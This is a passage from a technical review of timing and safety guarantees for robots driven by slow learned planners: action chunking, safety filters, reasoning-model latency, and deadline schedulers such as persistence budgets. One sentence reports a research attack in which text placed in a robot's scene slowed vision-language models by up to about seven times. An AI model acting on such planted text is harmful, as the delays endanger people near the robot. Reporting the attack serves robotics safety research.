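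Under this definition, the robot is not at fault in a collision if it is standing still, even if it has just stopped in someone's path. Suppose it pulls out 5 metres in front of a cyclist riding at 6 m/s and stops just before the cyclist arrives. A cyclist who takes one second to react and brakes at 4 m/s² needs 10.5 metres to stop, so they collide, but the robot is not at fault. It could be to blame under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which also considers whether a car left others enough room. Vaskov and colleagues acknowledge that the robot could be required to leave others room to brake or swerve, but this would need assumptions about how quickly and sensibly those others react. Orzechowski and colleagues consider a guarantee that the car will be at rest in any collision too weak for road traffic.

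### The charge of over-caution

Liu, Adu and colleagues (2023) object in *RADIUS* that worst-case predictions make robots too cautious because they must include events that almost never happen. Some evidence supports this. In trials that both planners completed, RTD was 15% slower than the lattice planner on the Segway and 24% slower on the electric vehicle. In all three of Orzechowski and colleagues' scenes, the car switched to its fail-safe trajectory even when no other vehicle was there. They blame their simple planner, which did not slow down early enough on the approach.

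A verified stop is much less restrictive than a worst-case check of the whole route, because the worst-case prediction only has to cover the time until the robot has stopped. In the hall with four people who walk at up to 1.5 m/s, a planner that looked four seconds ahead had to avoid about 95% of the floor. The robot in the first example stops at most two seconds after an observation, and in that time the four people could reach 28% of the floor. With a planning time of 0.1 seconds, that share falls to 10%. The planner can still use realistic predictions to choose its route, an approach Zheng and colleagues also favour. Orzechowski and colleagues add that better predictions make the robot less likely to need the stop.

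Liu and colleagues relax the check itself. Their planner still ends every plan with braking, but it accepts a plan if the risk of collision is below a limit that the user sets. The planner needs a probability distribution for each obstacle's position, and if a distribution is wrong, the limit is no longer guaranteed. The limit also applies to each plan separately. If a car makes two plans a second and each may have a collision risk of one in 10,000, the guarantee alone would allow an average of 0.72 collisions an hour. The true rate should be much lower, because the car replaces most plans before it reaches their later parts, but a designer would have to show that separately.

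## Running learned planners with slow inference

Learned planners rarely end their plans with a stop. Most output only the next second or two of movement and may need a quarter of a second or more to compute it.

The most common learned planner for robot arms and humanoids is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images, a written instruction and the robot's joint readings into movement commands. Usually, a vision-language backbone with several hundred million to several billion parameters interprets the images and instruction. A smaller action head then produces the commands, often by refining random noise in about ten passes.

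### Action chunks

If a VLA computed one command at a time, the robot would react too slowly. In *RAVEL* (2026), Chen, Yu and colleagues measured a median run time of 273 milliseconds for the widely used model π0.5 on an RTX 4090 graphics card, which allows fewer than four runs a second. According to *Leap-VLA* (2026), reacting to contact and moving objects requires a rate of 20 to 50 hertz. Most VLAs therefore output an action chunk, a sequence of commands for the next H control steps, where H may be 50.

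A planner that outputs commands in chunks can send them more often without making decisions more often. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a test of how well VLAs cope with changes in robot hardware, describes an arm that carries out a new command every 50 milliseconds while the network runs only once per eight commands. The arm uses its current position for each command, but new images influence its movements only every 400 milliseconds. When the benchmark was run at 100 hertz, π0.5 scored 0.93 under the official settings but 0.49 when it had to carry out every chunk to the end, so it performs well at high rates only if it can replan often.

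The simplest way to use chunks is to have the robot wait while the network computes the next one. Chen (2026) calculates in *Same Path, Less Time* that an inference time of 150 milliseconds would make a 20-hertz robot pause for three steps after every eight. To avoid these pauses, many robots continue with the old chunk during the computation, which engineers call asynchronous execution.

### How a late chunk goes wrong

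In asynchronous execution, the new chunk takes over d control steps after the observation it is based on. Qu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Tuner*, give an example with chunks of 12 commands and a delay of four steps:

- At step 5, the robot records an image, and the network begins to compute commands for steps 5 to 16.
- During steps 5 to 8, the robot carries out commands from the old chunk.
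- At step 9, the new chunk is ready. Its first four commands are out of date, so the robot skips them.
- During steps 9 to 16, the robot carries out the other eight commands, all based on the image from step 5.

The network chose the command for step 9 as if the robot would follow the new chunk from step 5. But the robot followed the old chunk through step 8, so it may be in a different position, and switching chunks can make it jerk. The scene may also have changed. The delay also makes the robot execute the last four commands of the chunk, which it would otherwise have discarded. These tend to be the least reliable because they are planned furthest ahead.

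At 20 hertz, the robot begins the last command 550 milliseconds after recording the image. If somebody pushes a cup just after step 5, the robot first sees the change at step 13 and first responds at step 17. The delay is 600 milliseconds, which is the 400-millisecond period plus the 200-millisecond latency. A cup sliding at 20 cm/s would move 12 centimetres in that time.

A chunk can also run out. If the robot requests a new chunk s steps after the last one took over, Chen shows that the commands last only if

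2d + s ≤ H.

The robot skips the first d commands, uses s more before its next request, and needs another d while it waits. In the example, d and s are both 4 and H is 12, so a computation that takes one step longer leaves the robot without a command. Chen's software then falls back to standstill by holding the arm in position. Repeating the last command would be more dangerous, because each command is a small displacement, so the arm would keep moving.

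Estimates of d can be far too low. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) lists latencies for π0, the predecessor of π0.5, that other researchers calculated from hardware speed. The latency for an RTX 4090 is 31 milliseconds, about a ninth of what Chen, Yu and colleagues measured for π0.5 on the same card. Agouzoul also rounds d down, so with 20-millisecond control steps, a 31-millisecond latency counts as one step, although the chunk is not ready until the second. A safety argument needs d to be rounded up, which is how Chen calculates it.

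### Remedies for delay

Agouzoul's study, from May 2026, compares four remedies under the same conditions:

- Real-time chunking keeps the commands that the robot will carry out during the computation fixed, and makes the network generate the rest of the new chunk to fit them.
- Training with simulated delay teaches the network to continue from such fixed commands, so it needs no extra computation on the robot.
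- Future-state conditioning, from Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, adds the commands still to be carried out to the robot's present position. The network then plans from where the robot will be, but still with the old image.
- Residual correction adds a small network that adjusts each command just before the robot carries it out, using the newest image.

Agouzoul tested them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with the small model SmolVLA. These are approximate success rates:

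| Method | No delay (%) | Delay of 20 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 61 | 10–12 |
| Real-time chunking | 75 | 20 |
| Training with simulated delays of up to 4 steps | 57 | 33 |
| Future-state conditioning, trained on delays of up to 16 steps | 57–61 | 56 |
| Residual correction | 70 | 58 |

Real-time chunking was the best method without delay but lost most of its advantage at long delays. Residual correction performed best at delays of four steps or more. It is the only one of the four methods that uses a fresh image for every command, and its network adds 7 milliseconds to a model that takes 405 milliseconds on an RTX 3090. On Kinetix, a set of fast two-dimensional physics tasks, residual correction solved more than 90% of trials with a delay of eight steps, while the version with no remedy for delay solved fewer than 40%.

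Each LIBERO figure comes from 400 trials, so the difference between 56% and 58% could easily be due to chance. Future-state conditioning also had an unfair advantage because it received the true future state from recorded demonstrations. All delays were constant, whereas real delays vary with the network connection and processor load.

Qu and colleagues compared nine methods, not including residual correction, on the same tasks and obtained a different ranking. With SmolVLA and a delay of five steps, real-time chunking succeeded in 60% of trials and asynchronous execution without a remedy in 78%. With π0.5 and a delay of 15 steps, future-state conditioning succeeded in 22%, compared with 32% without a remedy. Their own method, which predicts both the robot's state and the backbone's representation of the scene at the moment of takeover, did best in five of six comparisons. The ranking appears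 to depend on the model and the training, so a designer would have to repeat the comparison on the intended robot.

They also tested physical arms, including one in Minnesota controlled by a server in New York. They measured a latency of 0.8 to 0.9 seconds, so they requested each chunk one second ahead. This worked because every chunk arrived within a second in their tests, but nothing guaranteed that chunks would always arrive in time.

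Training with simulated delay gave the smoothest transitions between action chunks in all eight test conditions on physical arms, but it succeeded less often than Qu and colleagues' method in six of them. Qu and colleagues suspect that this training makes the robot too inclined to continue its previous motion when the scene requires a different one. A robot that moves smoothly may therefore be responding very little to what is happening around it.

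The harm from acting on old images is clearer when objects move. Chen, Yu and colleagues had a physical robot arm return table-tennis balls and grasp cubes on a conveyor belt, with 20 trials of each task per method. Their method, rolling inference, keeps a queue of partly computed commands and finishes only the next one in each control step. The backbone runs separately, so the action head never waits for it.

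| Method | Image age, median (ms) | Image age, 95th percentile (ms) | Balls returned (%) | Cubes grasped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot waits for each chunk | 309 | 456 | 0 | 0 |
| Asynchronous, no remedy | 236 | 307 | 5 | 20 |
| Real-time chunking | 465 | 641 | 0 | 0 |
| Future-state conditioning | 244 | 331 | 25 | 90 |
| Rolling inference | 118 | 167 | 75 | 95 |

Real-time chunking used the oldest images because its corrections take extra computing time. With future-state conditioning, the images were about as old as in the version without a remedy, but the robot grasped more than four times as many cubes. A cube on a belt moves predictably, so an old image may be enough if the robot allows for its own motion, but a table-tennis ball leaves less time to react.

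The software also has to track the age of its information, counting from the moment the camera recorded the image. In a simulated test, the action head received the age of the backbone's output as an input. Success fell from 45% to 17% when the experimenters reset this age to zero each time a new output arrived, which ignored the time the backbone had spent computing it.

### Slow reasoning, fast action

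Rolling inference is one of several designs, including Figure's Helix, that run the backbone and the action head at different rates. The two parts of *NebulaVLA* (2026), a model for robot arms, run at about 10 and 20 hertz.

The action head needs its own fresh images and training to handle the mismatch between current inputs and the backbone's last output. *Leap-VLA* points out that this output describes a past scene. In many models, it also includes the robot's old position as text, which contradicts the new joint readings as soon as the robot moves.

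In *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the action head the current image during training and the backbone an image from a random number of frames earlier, up to the longest delay they had measured on the running system. The action head receives the current image through a separate encoder. In an ablation with a frozen 4-billion-parameter backbone, adding this encoder raised the success rate from 55% to 69.5%.

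In DASH, the action head runs at 20 hertz with any backbone from 0.8 to 8 billion parameters. If the robot had to wait for the backbone, the rate would be 9.7 hertz with the smallest backbone and 4.1 hertz with the largest. In simulation, DASH succeeded 1 to 6 percentage points more often than a version that waits, but with 250 trials each, the difference could be due to chance. Running the action head and backbone separately without DASH's special training gave no improvement. On a physical humanoid, DASH completed 23 of 24 pick-and-place trials, while the waiting version completed 16 of 24. Wang and colleagues attribute that gap to the way DASH aligns overlapping chunks. The objects in these trials did not move on their own.

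Li and colleagues apply the same idea to LMDrive, the simulated driving agent that repeats every command once. The original 7-billion-parameter backbone adds one camera frame to its stored description of the scene every 200 milliseconds. A new 337-million-parameter network reads this description and the current frame every 50 milliseconds and outputs the next points on the car's path. They trained the new network on descriptions that lacked a random number of the latest frames.

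On 32 short routes, the average share of the route completed rose from 37% to 94%. Most of this improvement came from the new network rather than its rate, since the network still completed 82% at 10 hertz. Running at 20 hertz also reduced red-light violations by a third. But collisions with other vehicles rose from 3.2 per kilometre with the original agent to 11.2. Li and colleagues write that "nothing here should be read as evidence of road readiness".

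The timing would not hold on a real car either. The model takes 32 milliseconds per step, and every fourth step it also adds a frame, which takes another 21. If the two run one after the other, that step takes 53 milliseconds, more than the 50 available, although the average stays below 40. The simulator waited for each step to finish, and the median step took 58 milliseconds, including sensor formatting and other overhead.

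A failure of the slow part of a two-speed system can also go unnoticed. In DASH, no process waits for another, so if the backbone crashed, the action head would keep sending 20 commands a second based on the backbone's last output. The training covered delays only up to the longest one measured, and nobody knows how the robot would behave with longer ones. The robot's failure monitor therefore also has to check the age of the backbone's output.

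### Success is not safety

All these methods make a robot more likely to complete its task despite a delay, but none provides any safety guarantee. They don't define a failure set or a safe set, and training a network on delays of up to 16 steps doesn't guarantee any limit on what it may do, whether the delay is within that range or beyond it.

A planner can have a high success rate and still collide often. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed extra objects in LIBERO scenes and ran π0.5 without a filter. In one group of tasks with moving obstacles, the robot completed 79% of trials, but in 90% of trials it hit an object it should have avoided.

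### A filter that reads the model's attention

Robot arms pose an unusual difficulty for safety filters because the arm has to touch one object and avoid the others, so the filter must identify the object the model is targeting. Earlier filters used a separate vision-language model for this, which was so slow that they queried it only once, at the start of the task.

Park and colleagues use the VLA itself to identify the target object. Transformer networks contain many attention heads, components that weight some parts of the input more than others. One head in π0.5 reliably gave most weight to the object that the arm was about to approach. Their filter, KNOWS, treats that object as the target and all others as obstacles. If no object clearly receives the most weight, it treats them all as obstacles. It then encloses the gripper and each object in an ellipsoid and makes the smallest change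 to the command that satisfies a barrier condition. If no command satisfies the condition, it triggers an emergency stop.

The filter has to finish within the 50-millisecond control period. Park and colleagues measured these averages over 200 steps:

| Part of the filter | Mean latency (ms) |
|---|---|
| Finding the objects in the image | 19.3 |
| Computing their positions | 9.1 |
| Identifying the target | 9.4 |
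| Solving the quadratic program | 11.4 |
| Whole filter | 49.3 |

The mean leaves 0.7 milliseconds to spare, but it doesn't guarantee that every step finishes on time. If the times followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, about a quarter of the steps would overrun. The VLA takes another 243 milliseconds per chunk of eight commands, or about 30 per command, so the system keeps up only if the VLA and the filter run in parallel. The attention comes from those VLA runs, so the choice of target may be several steps old even when the object positions are new.

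Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a filter that received the obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. Averaged over their four groups of tasks, the share of trials with a collision was:

| Obstacle | No filter (%) | Position fixed at start (%) | KNOWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, near the target | 88 | 18 | 24 |
| Stationary, in the arm's path | 77 | 24 | 31 |
| Moving | 76 | 71 | 27 |

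The filter that used a fixed obstacle position worked well until the obstacle moved, and then prevented almost no collisions. KNOWS still had collisions in about a quarter of the trials. It protects only the gripper, so the elbow can hit things, and its camera-based estimates of an object's size or position are sometimes wrong. Its barrier condition also treats each object as stationary during a control step. Park and colleagues call their barrier function a practical safety margin rather than a formal certificate. The safety theorem for barrier functions doesn't apply to a filter with these gaps, even though the filter solves the same kind of quadratic program.

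### A slow filter is a second slow planner

Some safety rules depend on what the user wants, such as keeping away from the wine bottle but not the milk. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a filter that takes such rules as text. It uses the backbone of π0.5 to encode the images and the rule. A small critic network then approximates the Hamilton–Jacobi value of the proposed command. If the value is too low, another small network, the safety actor, proposes a safer command.

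Encoding takes 42 milliseconds and each small network less than half a millisecond. If the robot carries out the safety actor's first proposal, the filter takes about 43 milliseconds and fits into the 50-millisecond control period on average. Tabbara and colleagues wanted to disturb the task less, so in their main experiments the filter generates up to 200 alternative commands, evaluates them all and picks the safe one closest to the original. This takes about 220 milliseconds, more than four times the control period. The simulator paused while the filter ran, so the delay did not affect the results.

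A physical robot would keep moving while the filter searched for alternatives. The search begins only after the critic rejects a command, so the filter is slowest when the robot is closest to danger. In one task, the gripper can move 5 centimetres along each axis per control step. If the robot repeated its previous command during the search, the gripper could travel 22 centimetres towards the bottle before the safer command arrived.

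The search took extra time but did little to improve safety. In a task where the arm had to move a block past forbidden objects, the filter reduced collisions from 76% of trials to 46% with the search and to 44% in the faster version. The search mainly helped the robot complete a stacking task, which it did in 52% of trials instead of 33%. Tabbara and colleagues state that their filter does not guarantee that the robot obeys the rule.

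A larger model would not necessarily judge danger better. One study showed images to eleven vision-language models and asked whether the robot had disturbed a forbidden object. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of the violations. The study concluded that such models were not yet reliable enough to define the failure set of a running filter.

A filter that needs several control periods to produce an output has the same problems as a slow planner. Its observations are old by the time it finishes, its average latency doesn't bound how late an output can be, and the robot needs something safe to do in the meantime. The extreme case in Park and colleagues' comparison is a filter that located the obstacle only once, so its information was as old as the task. Adding such a filter to a slow planner creates a system with two components that may finish late, and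 neither can be the last check before the motors.

The slow filter can still list the forbidden objects, as long as a faster filter enforces the list. The fast filter would need its own position measurements and a bounded running time, and it would keep the arm away from every object on the current list. If the list became too old, the fast filter could treat everything within reach as forbidden, as KNOWS does when it can't identify the target. The robot then couldn't pick anything up until the slow filter produced a new list.

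## Replacing the planner's missing time bound with a deadline

A designer who cannot limit how long a planner takes to produce a plan can still limit how long the machine follows the old one. The fast layer has to calculate when the old plan will stop being safe, and start the fallback before then if no new plan has arrived. Two methods from 2026 compute such deadlines, one suited to controllers that replan within milliseconds and the other to language models that may reason for a minute or more.

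### Why reasoning models have no useful time bound

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. It generates one token, or word fragment, at a time, so its response time is roughly the number of tokens multiplied by the time per token. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) gave Qwen3-8B the same mathematics question several times. One response reached the right answer after 1,478 tokens, and another reached a wrong answer after 3,032. A third hit the 4,096-token limit in the middle of a calculation. On a robot's computer generating ten tokens a second, these responses would take about two and a half, five and seven minutes.

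*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) reports on 1,000 chatbot prompts, each with 100 responses. On average, a prompt's 99th-percentile response length was 10.8 times its median. The paper also proves that response lengths have a power-law tail if p, the chance that a response ends at the next token, varies between responses with a probability density proportional to p^(α−1) near zero. The share of responses longer than n tokens then falls only in proportion to 1/n^α. If α is 1 and 3% of responses exceed some token limit, the limit would have to be 30,000 times as high for only one response in a million to exceed it.

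Some responses never end because the model keeps repeating the same text. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on competition mathematics. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its larger teacher model looped in 4%. Loops were more common on harder problems. Adding some randomness to the choice of tokens removed most loops, but the small model's responses were still longer than its teacher's.

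The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar behaviour in Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a robot. On a "non-trivial fraction" of prompts, the model reasoned indefinitely, so the evaluators imposed a limit of 32,000 tokens. Generating that many tokens at ten a second would take nearly an hour. Attackers can also cause delays. Han, Wu and Chen (2026) slowed the responses of vision-language models by a factor of up to 6.96 by placing text in the scene, as described in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*.

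### Reasoning budgets

A planner with no time bound can be given a reasoning budget, a limit on the number of tokens it may generate before it answers. Stating the budget in the prompt does not reliably enforce it. In a test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when prompted to use 256, and 735 when prompted to use 1,024.

Software can enforce the limit by stopping the model, but the model may not have answered by then. Of the 278,700 responses that Jiang and colleagues collected from ten model configurations, 3.42% were unfinished at the 4,096-token limit. For some of the more accurate models, this was the most common failure. In 13,870 responses to the test questions, Qwen3.5-9B gave 285 wrong answers and left 1,350 unfinished.

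*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes a gentler method. When the budget runs out, the software lets the model finish its sentence, then inserts the marker that normally ends the reasoning so that the model moves on to its answer. But with short budgets, the model often kept reasoning after the marker.

Even a strictly enforced token budget does not limit how long the planner takes, because the time per token can vary. Iqbal ran Qwen3-4B on a Jetson AGX Orin, a computer made for robots. The model generated 10 tokens a second when the Orin had no other work, but only 5.9 when the Orin was also processing 30 camera frames a second. A timing bound would also need a guaranteed limit on the time per token.

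Robots often need less reasoning than their models provide. In 44% of cases in *DIRECT* (2026), a model without a reasoning phase planned household tasks at least as well as its reasoning counterpart, in less than 2% of the time. *PACE* (2026) also finds that more reasoning does not always produce a better plan, and adapts the reasoning budget to the task. *When Should a Robot Think?* (2026) trains a policy to decide when the robot should reason. The policy handled varying latency better than the alternatives, but every method tested did worse as the variation grew. These methods shorten the typical wait for a plan but do not limit the longest one.

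### What still holds if the planner never answers

Some of the guarantees in earlier sections depend on the planner's response time, while others depend only on the fast layer:

| Guarantee | What it requires | If the planner never answers |
|---|---|---|
| The command now in force stays safe until the next one | A known longest hold time | Fails, unless the command is to stand still where that is safe |
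| A delay shield permits only safe actions | Information no older than the k steps in its model | Fails if k has to include the planner's delay |
| The machine has a new valid plan in every period | A planner that finishes in every period | Fails |
| The machine reaches its goal | An answer at some point | Fails |
| A safety filter keeps the machine in its safe set | A measurement, a check and a fallback command in every control cycle | Holds |
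| The machine can always carry out the stop at the end of its plan | A timer and brakes that act on time | Holds |
| An irreversible action starts only if its preconditions are true | A fresh measurement at dispatch | Holds |

For example, the robot one metre from a wall could hold a speed of 2 m/s for only half a second, while the lunar rover could wait for its planner indefinitely before removing a module.

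The remaining guarantees keep the machine safe, but they don't specify when it should request a new plan. If it requests one too late, it will stop before the plan arrives, even if the planner takes no longer than usual.

### The persistence budget

Suppose the current plan will stay safe for another 19 milliseconds and a new plan takes 20 milliseconds to compute. The new plan will be a millisecond late, but a monitor that only tests whether the current plan is safe now will not detect the problem. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) gives this example and addresses the problem with a persistence budget Φ, a guaranteed lower bound on how many more seconds the current plan will stay safe.

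Malik derives Φ from a function h(x) similar to a control barrier function. The current plan is valid as long as h is at least h_min, and while the machine follows it, h can fall no faster than some known rate:

ḣ ≥ −α(h).

When h has the value s, it therefore needs at least ds/α(s) seconds to fall by a small amount ds. Adding up these times from the present value down to h_min gives

Φ(x) = ∫ ds/α(s), from h_min to h(x).

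By the chain rule, Φ changes at the rate ḣ/α(h), which is at least −1, so the budget shrinks by at most one second per second. If a robot is 5 metres from a wall and its plan never moves it towards the wall faster than 2 m/s, then α is 2 and Φ is 2.5 seconds.

The integral is infinite for the barrier filter's usual choice of α(h) = γh with h_min = 0, because the filter slows the robot so that h never reaches zero. But an old plan does not slow the robot by itself, so Malik requires α to be positive everywhere, including at h_min.

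While the machine is running, a scheduler evaluates Φ every Δt seconds. It asks for a new plan when

Φ ≤ L + 2Δt,

where L is the worst-case time to compute, send, verify and adopt the new plan. At the previous check Φ was still above L + 2Δt, so it is now above L + Δt. If the plan arrives within L seconds, more than Δt of the old budget remains. The scheduler accepts the new plan only if the new plan's own budget is greater than Δt, and it switches to the fallback whenever a check finds Φ ≤ Δt.

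### A car-following example

In Malik's example, one car follows another, and h is the gap minus 5.55 metres. Those 5.55 metres consist of a minimum gap of 3 metres, 0.5 metres for measurement error and 2.05 metres for reacting and braking when the gap is closing at 4 m/s. In the worst case, the front car brakes at 6 m/s² while the rear car accelerates at 2 m/s², so the closing speed grows by 8 m/s every second. Malik restricts the example to states in which the closing speed is at most √(16 + 16h) m/s. Using this limit as α gives

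Φ = (√(16 + 16h) − 4) / 8.

Solving for h gives h = 4Φ² + 4Φ, so the margin needed at the trigger grows with the square of the latency. The formula ignores the example's speed limit of 20 m/s, which also limits the closing speed if the front car doesn't reverse. With Δt = 5 milliseconds, the scheduler must ask for a new plan at these margins:

| Worst replanning latency L (s) | h from the formula (m) | h with the speed limit (m) |
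|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 5 | 120 | 84 |
| 30 | 3,722 | 584 |

A margin of 8 metres is practical on a road, but 584 metres is too large. The budget correctly shows that a car following another at ordinary distances cannot wait half a minute for a new plan.

Malik compared five schedulers in simulation, with replanning latencies between 10 and 100 milliseconds and checks every 5 to 50 milliseconds. Each scheduler has six rows of results:

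| When the scheduler asks for a new plan | Requests per row | Rows with a safety violation | Time per check (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At fixed intervals | 1–625 | 0 | 3 |
| When the gap is at most 3 m | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| When the gap is at most 5.55 m | 1–35 | 6 | 3 |
| When a simulation of the worst case reaches 5.55 m | 0 | 0 | 121 |
| When Φ ≤ L + 2Δt | 0–8 | 0 | 2 |

The schedulers that used only the present gap reacted too late every time. The persistence budget was as safe as simulating the worst case at every check and took about a sixtieth of the computing time. But the simulation took only 121 microseconds, or 2.4% of a 5-millisecond interval, so the machine in this example had time for either method.

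In the tests, the new trigger fired in only two of its six rows. The smallest margin in any of them was 0.44 metres, for which Φ is exactly 0.1 seconds, so the trigger could fire only if L + 2Δt was at least that long. The fallback never ran under this scheduler. The results therefore show that Φ takes little computation and avoids needless requests, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a plan is late.

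### Does the safety proof need a finite L?

Malik proves safety on the assumption that L is finite. That would rule out reasoning models, but most of the proof never uses the assumption:

- **Between checks.** If Φ is greater than Δt at one check, it is still positive at the next, because it loses at most one second per second.
- **Switching to the fallback.** The first time a check finds Φ ≤ Δt, Φ is still positive for the same reason. The fallback then works if the designer has verified it for every state with 0 < Φ ≤ Δt and it starts at once.
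- **Adopting a new plan.** The new plan's own budget lasts until the next check, however long the planner took.
- **Waiting for the planner.** Here Malik uses L to show that more than Δt of the old budget remains when the new plan arrives.

The last step is unnecessary for safety, because if the plan never arrives, the old budget keeps running down and a later check starts the fallback. A finite L guarantees only progress, meaning that an acceptable plan arrives before the fallback starts. Malik similarly observes that late or rejected plans only use up the budget. A designer using a reasoning model could therefore set L to, say, the 99th percentile of the model's latency. If that turned out to be too low, the machine would stop more often but would not become unsafe.

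Each plan also has a maximum age, which Malik calls a policy deadline. If a plan has passed this age and Φ is at most L + Δt, the scheduler switches to the fallback immediately. This branch needs more care because the assumption about the fallback covers only states with Φ up to Δt. With L = 1 second and Δt = 5 milliseconds, the designer has verified the fallback only for the last 5 milliseconds of the budget, but the scheduler may switch to it with up to 1.005 seconds left.

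Having more time left does not always make stopping easier. In the car example, Φ = 1.005 seconds corresponds to a gap of 13.6 metres and a permitted closing speed of 12 m/s. With a reaction time of 0.18 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the rear car needs 14.2 metres to lose that speed, so it hits the front car even if the front car doesn't brake. The permitted speed is too high, because staying below it from this state would take a deceleration of 8 m/s². A designer could fix the branch by verifying the fallback for every state with Φ up to L + Δt. If L has no limit, that means every state in which a plan may be in force. It would be simpler to remove the branch and let the old plan run until the ordinary check stops it.

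The example's ordinary fallback is also flawed, because its 2.05-metre allowance is enough only if the front car keeps its speed. Suppose the rear car drives at 14 m/s and the front car at 10 m/s, and both brake at 6 m/s². The RSS formula then requires a gap of 10.5 metres, but the example lets the gap shrink to about 5.55 metres before the fallback starts. The theorem still holds, since it leaves the designer to verify the fallback, but the example's numbers are not safe to reuse.

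The scheduler can also stop requesting plans. It sends a request only when Φ crosses the threshold and never while another request is pending, so a planner that hangs blocks all later requests. After a rejected plan, the scheduler sends another request only if Φ recovers and crosses the threshold again, or if the plan passes its maximum age. Neither problem makes the machine unsafe, but a designer would want a timeout and a retry.

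### The latest safe moment to brake

Malik's budget requires a guaranteed limit on how fast the margin can shrink. Among pedestrians, that limit leaves very little time, because the area each person could reach soon fills a corridor. Iqbal's staleness deadlines allow more time by replacing the worst case with a statistical prediction.

Iqbal's simulated robot drives through a building with corridors 3 metres wide, and can take either of two routes to a goal 25 metres away. In each mission, Qwen3-4B interprets one message, either a sign that closes a corridor or a delivery request whose destination the model has to infer. The robot follows its existing route while the model reasons, although the answer may show that the route is wrong.

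The software considers 51 moments at which the robot could begin to brake, from 0 to 10 seconds ahead in steps of 0.2 seconds. For each moment s, it simulates the robot following the route until s and then braking to a standstill. It widens this trajectory by a margin for tracking errors and checks its distance from the walls and from the predicted pedestrians. The deadline is

T_safe = the largest s whose trajectory passes the check.

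The robot's clock triggers braking at T_safe, whether or not the model has responded, or immediately if no trajectory passes. The deadline corresponds to the time-to-react in Pek and Althoff's fail-safe planner for cars, which checks every position that other road users could legally reach. The software must compute the deadline quickly, and the clock and brakes must keep working while the language model is using the same computer.

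A robot that starts too close to a wall would fail every check and could never leave, so Iqbal only requires it to avoid getting any closer. The check also skips every moment when the robot is standing still, and this exception has larger consequences.

### Calibrated regions for pedestrians

Each predicted pedestrian has a disc around it that grows with time. Iqbal sizes the discs with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past prediction errors to construct a region with a known chance of containing the true value.

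Suppose a designer records 99 scenes, sorts them by their largest prediction error, and uses the 95th smallest of these errors as the radius. If a new scene comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being within the radius. In general, with N scenes and a permitted failure rate δ, the radius is the error with rank (N + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. When δ is 5% and there are fewer than 19 scenes, that rank is higher than N, so the method gives no finite radius. Iqbal first divides each error by the growth of the disc up to that moment, so that one number sets the size of the disc at all times.

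The margin for the robot's own tracking errors comes from simulated drives in the same way, with a failure rate ζ. Adding the two failure rates shows that the robot and the pedestrians all stay within their margins with probability at least 1 − δ − ζ. If both rates were 5%, this lower bound would be 90% for each stretch of driving. Such a guarantee is much weaker than a worst-case one, and Iqbal does not state which rates the experiments used.

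The ranking argument also requires exchangeability, which means the new scene could just as well have been one of the recorded ones. People's reactions to the robot can break this condition. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pedestrians who cross in front of a slow car. Recordings of them do not show what pedestrians do when the car accelerates. A smaller radius lets the car drive more aggressively, which changes how people behave and therefore the radius the car needs. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as other reasons exchangeability can fail.

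Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose starting with a radius large enough for any permitted driving style and improving it in rounds. After each round, they recalculate the radius from new recordings and add a margin equal to the most that the next change in the car's commands could shift a pedestrian's path. The method requires a known limit on how strongly people react to the car, which is hard to establish for real pedestrians. It also requires a lot of data, at least 600 recordings in every round for a failure rate of 5% at 95% confidence.

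In Iqbal's simulations, exchangeability holds because the simulator also produces the calibration scenes and the pedestrians ignore the robot. In a real building, people slow down, step aside or stop to look at the robot, so a designer would have to record them near a robot that drives the same way as the deployed one.

### Checking the new plan on time

When the language model answers, the software marks corridors as open or closed, and a conventional planner finds a new route. The robot keeps moving while the software checks this route, so the check has to start from the robot's predicted position rather than its current one.

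Iqbal schedules the switch to happen a fixed time after the answer. The software predicts a range for each of the robot's four state variables (two coordinates, heading and speed) at that moment. These ranges form a four-dimensional box, and the software checks the new route from each of its 16 corners against the same walls, discs and margins. The robot adopts the route only if the check succeeds before the scheduled switch. Otherwise the old deadline still applies. The robot may therefore stop if the check is slow, but it won't follow an unchecked route.

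Two details weaken this argument. Clear routes from all 16 corners do not guarantee a clear route from every state inside the box. Also, if the check takes longer than one control period, the controller repeats its last command until the check finishes, so the safety margin would have to cover the longest time a command can be held this way.

### Results of 81,000 missions

Iqbal tested nine methods of setting the reasoning budget, for two kinds of message and three inference speeds, with 1,500 missions for each combination. Some of these methods used one budget for every message, while others chose a budget for each message according to how long the robot could continue before it had to brake. The missions replayed answers that Iqbal had recorded from Qwen3-4B, with the delay each computer would have caused. Four pedestrians who never gave way walked through the building.

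The targets were at most 3% close calls (contact while the robot was moving, or a distance below 10 centimetres), 5% wrong decisions and 10% late arrivals. A policy passed only if results that good would have had a probability below 0.6% if its true risk were equal to the target. For wrong decisions, this meant no more than about 3.5% of the 1,500 missions.

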